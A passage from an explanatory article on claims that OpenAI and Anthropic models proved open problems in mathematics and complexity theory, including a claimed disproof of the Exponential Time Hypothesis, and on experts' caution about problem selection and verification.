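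Human readers can also find more in a manuscript than its publisher noticed. In November OpenAI released a paper on the speed of matrix multiplication, and Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found in it a claimed lower bound on the size of circuits that detect repeated items in a list. If correct, the bound would be the kind of result complexity theorists have sought since the early 1970s. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reported in December that OpenAI had not announced the bound separately and that nobody had fully verified it.

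### Which problems gave way

If most of the October proofs hold up, hundreds of open problems needed only a few hours of computing each, so they were open for reasons other than the lack of a feasible method. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint something similar about Yang–Mills existence, the proof of which builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable foundation for the other half of the problem, the mass gap, and guesses that its solution is "pretty far off".

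However, these successes are on selected problems, and the selection is hard to judge. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the more specialised questions, and suggested that the model had generated them itself. If so, the list may favour questions that suited the model's methods. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this.

The thousands of problems without a published result would be at least as informative. Some of the conjectures may be false, others may have no proof from the usual axioms, and some may have proofs too long or too hard for any current method to find. The model may also have missed short, simple proofs. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would let other researchers start to tell these cases apart.

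None of the solved problems shows that finding proofs of bounded length is easy in general. The October result most relevant to worst-case hardness is the claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In it, OpenAI's model gives a method for counting the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula in subexponential time, meaning that the number of steps eventually falls below cⁿ for every c > 1. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the Lean proof covers a slightly weaker time bound, which would still refute the hypothesis.

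Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, are leading a review with Williams. They asked that nobody treat their participation as certification, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Anthropic has also announced a disproof, and both claims were still awaiting an expert verdict on 7 November, as the title of *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) indicates.

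Even a correct disproof might make no practical difference. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's method beats trying every assignment only for formulas with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. That figure comes from a minor news site and lacks independent confirmation. If it is right, the method would improve the known worst-case bound without speeding up work on any formula anyone could write down.
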